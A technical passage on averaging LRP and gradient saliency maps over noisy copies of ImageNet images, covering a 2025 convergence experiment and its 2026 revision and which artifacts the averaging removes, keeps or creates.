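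This independence also requires a fixed starting relevance. LRP usually starts from the class score, in which case the whole map grows with that score, which larger weights can raise.

### The 2025 experiment and its 2026 revision

In their convergence experiment, Binder and colleagues measured the distance between two separate averages, each of 25, 50 or 100 maps, for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. They computed the maps with ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T on copies of each image altered by either Gaussian noise or random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

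On ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and 50 maps per average, the median distance for the gradient was 546 times that for α1β0 and 85 times that for α2β1. Scaling each average so that its squared values added up to 1 reduced these ratios to 2.6 and 1.1.

The scaled figures compare noise more fairly, because the unscaled distance also depends on how large a method's values are. Suppose one method's two averages for a pair of pixels are (100, 50) and (98, 52), and another's are (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02). The first method's two pictures look almost the same, while the second method's swap the bright and dark pixels, yet the first method's unscaled distance is 200 times as large. After scaling, the second method's distance is about 26 times as large as the first's.

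Binder and colleagues scaled the averages rather than the individual maps, so a single map with very large values can still dominate its average.

Binder and colleagues revised the figures in their 2026 supplement. The table shows the distance between averaged maps for the gradient, or for gradient × input, divided by the distance for each αβ setting. All figures are for ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and 50 maps.

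| Comparison | 2025, unscaled | 2025, scaled | 2026, unscaled | 2026, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient / α1β0 | 546 | 2.6 | 447 | 1.1 |
| Gradient / α2β1 | 85 | 1.1 | 71 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input / α1β0 | 338 | 6.8 | 528 | 6.9 |
| Gradient × input / α2β1 | 52 | 2.9 | 84 | 3.0 |

In the 2026 figures, scaled α2β1 averages are about twice as far apart as gradient averages. The gradient was also more stable than α2β1 under Gaussian noise on the other two networks, with ratios of about 0.8. Under the brightness and colour changes, α2β1 was more stable on all three networks, with ratios from 1.5 to 2.5. The way the copies differ therefore determines which method converges faster.

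The 2025 paper's use of squared gradients may explain the revision. Squaring exaggerates large values, so a few extreme copies can dominate an average. This would also fit the change in how the unscaled ratio for α1β0 grew as the number of maps rose from 25 to 100. In the 2025 figures, the ratio rose from 447 to 655, which means the squared gradient converged more slowly than α1β0. In the 2026 figures, it rose only from 434 to 463.

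The comparison with gradient × input matters more for choosing an LRP rule, because LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input in a ReLU network. The scaled ratios for this comparison hardly changed between the two versions. Averages of 50 α1β0 maps differed from one another about one-seventh as much as averages of 50 gradient × input maps. If these differences shrink with the square root of the number of maps, LRP-0 would need at least 2,400 maps to become as stable as α1β0 is with 50.

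### Which artifacts averaging can remove

Averaging works best on the speckle of LRP-0, which changes abruptly when neurons switch on or off. For example, the earlier neuron with contributions of +3, −2.9 and +0.1 might switch off in 30% of the noisy copies. If its message from the layers above stays the same, the average keeps about 70% of the red and blue marks it leaves on its inputs. If the message is instead +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the marks cancel. Much of the smoothing must therefore come from changes higher up in the network.

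The noise must be strong enough to make the LRP-0 maps differ from one another. With noise as weak as Gibaru and Nyiri used, the maps would be so similar that averaging them would remove almost none of the speckle.

Averaging can also spread out the dots that winner-take-all leaves at max-pooling layers. In the earlier block with activations of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, moderate noise changes which input is largest from copy to copy, so each gets roughly a quarter of the relevance on average. If one input is far larger than the others, it stays the largest and the dot remains.

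It is less clear whether the removed speckle was an artifact. *SmoothGrad* raises the possibility that scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses the same averaging, still treats the question as open.

### Which artifacts remain

Noise doesn't move the windows of a strided convolution, so the grid they cause appears in the same place in every map. Removing the speckle may even make the grid easier to see.

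Shifting the image works better. Raulf and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to average the maps of slightly shifted copies. It was intended partly for networks with a large stride in the first layer. The software shifts each map back before averaging, which moves the grid relative to the picture. Four shifts are enough to even out a grid that repeats every two pixels, but a grid that repeats every 32 pixels would need up to 1,024. Like other smoothing, this hides a grid that comes from the network itself.

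Averaging can't restore class information. If the α1β0 maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical on every noisy copy, their averages will be nearly identical too. Fast convergence of the average and weak dependence on the class can occur together, because both are more likely when a map changes little.

Some noise comes from the weights rather than the image. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) found that gradients contain noise from the random choice of initial weights and training batches, and that this noise is often stronger than the signal. All the noisy copies of an image go through the same trained network, so averaging their maps doesn't average over different training runs. Averaging maps from several separately trained networks would reduce this noise, but the result would no longer explain any single network.

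A single extreme value can also dominate a pixel's average. If 99 maps give a pixel 0.01 and one gives it 1,000 because of a tiny denominator, the average is about 10. This may explain the γ rule's behaviour on EfficientNetV2-S in the 2026 figures. With γ = 1,000 and Gaussian noise, the unscaled ratio of the gradient's distance to the γ rule's distance fell from 0.9 to 0.4 as the number of maps rose from 25 to 100. If the gradient's distance halved, as the square-root rate predicts, the γ rule's distance hardly shrank. Taking each pixel's median over the copies would limit the effect of extreme maps, but the medians need not add up to the score.

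Averaging weakens one artifact of the α2β1 rule but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with contributions of +3 and −0.01, the second input got a relevance of −1. If noise makes its contribution positive in about half of the copies, it gets almost no relevance in those copies, so its average is about −0.5, still far too large in magnitude for such a small contribution.

### New artifacts from the added noise

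The noise can also create relevance where there was none. If the first layer uses α1β0, a pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance in the original image, but it contributes positively in about half of the noisy copies, and nothing cancels these contributions in the average map. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the pixel's average positive contribution is 40% of what a noise-free pixel with the value 1 would contribute through a positive weight of the same size. Averaging more maps makes this background relevance smoother but doesn't remove it.

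Noise may push pixels beyond the limits in the bounded-input rule's formula. For example, a white pixel with an upper limit of 1 might become 1.05. With a weight of −1, its term is then −0.05, although the rule assumes that no term is negative. Clipping the noisy pixels to the allowed range prevents this.

### The average explains altered images

An averaged map describes how the network treats the noisy copies, which may differ from how it treats the original. For gradients, the average over the copies equals the gradient of the average score, so the map describes a smoothed version of the network's function.

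LRP has no such general equivalence, but averaging shifts the total relevance in a similar way. If the original image scores 12 and the noisy copies score 9 on average, a rule that conserves relevance gives an averaged map that sums to 9. The network may even assign some copies to another class.

How much this matters depends on the noise level. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet networks gives pixel values a range of about 4.4. If the software adds the noise after this step, the standard deviation of 0.05 in *SmoothLRP* is about 1% of the range, while the value of 1 that Binder and colleagues used is about 23%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends 5 to 20%, with about 50 noisy copies of the input.

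A user should report the noise level and the number of maps averaged, and check how often the prediction changes on the noisy copies. Pixel flipping on the original image would help show whether the averaged map still ranks the pixels well for the prediction it is meant to explain.

The mismatch is smaller when the prediction is also an average. In medical imaging, some systems run a model on several altered copies of an image and combine the outputs. This practice motivated Binder and colleagues' work. If the system averages the class scores and LRP conserves them, the averaged map adds up to the score the system uses.
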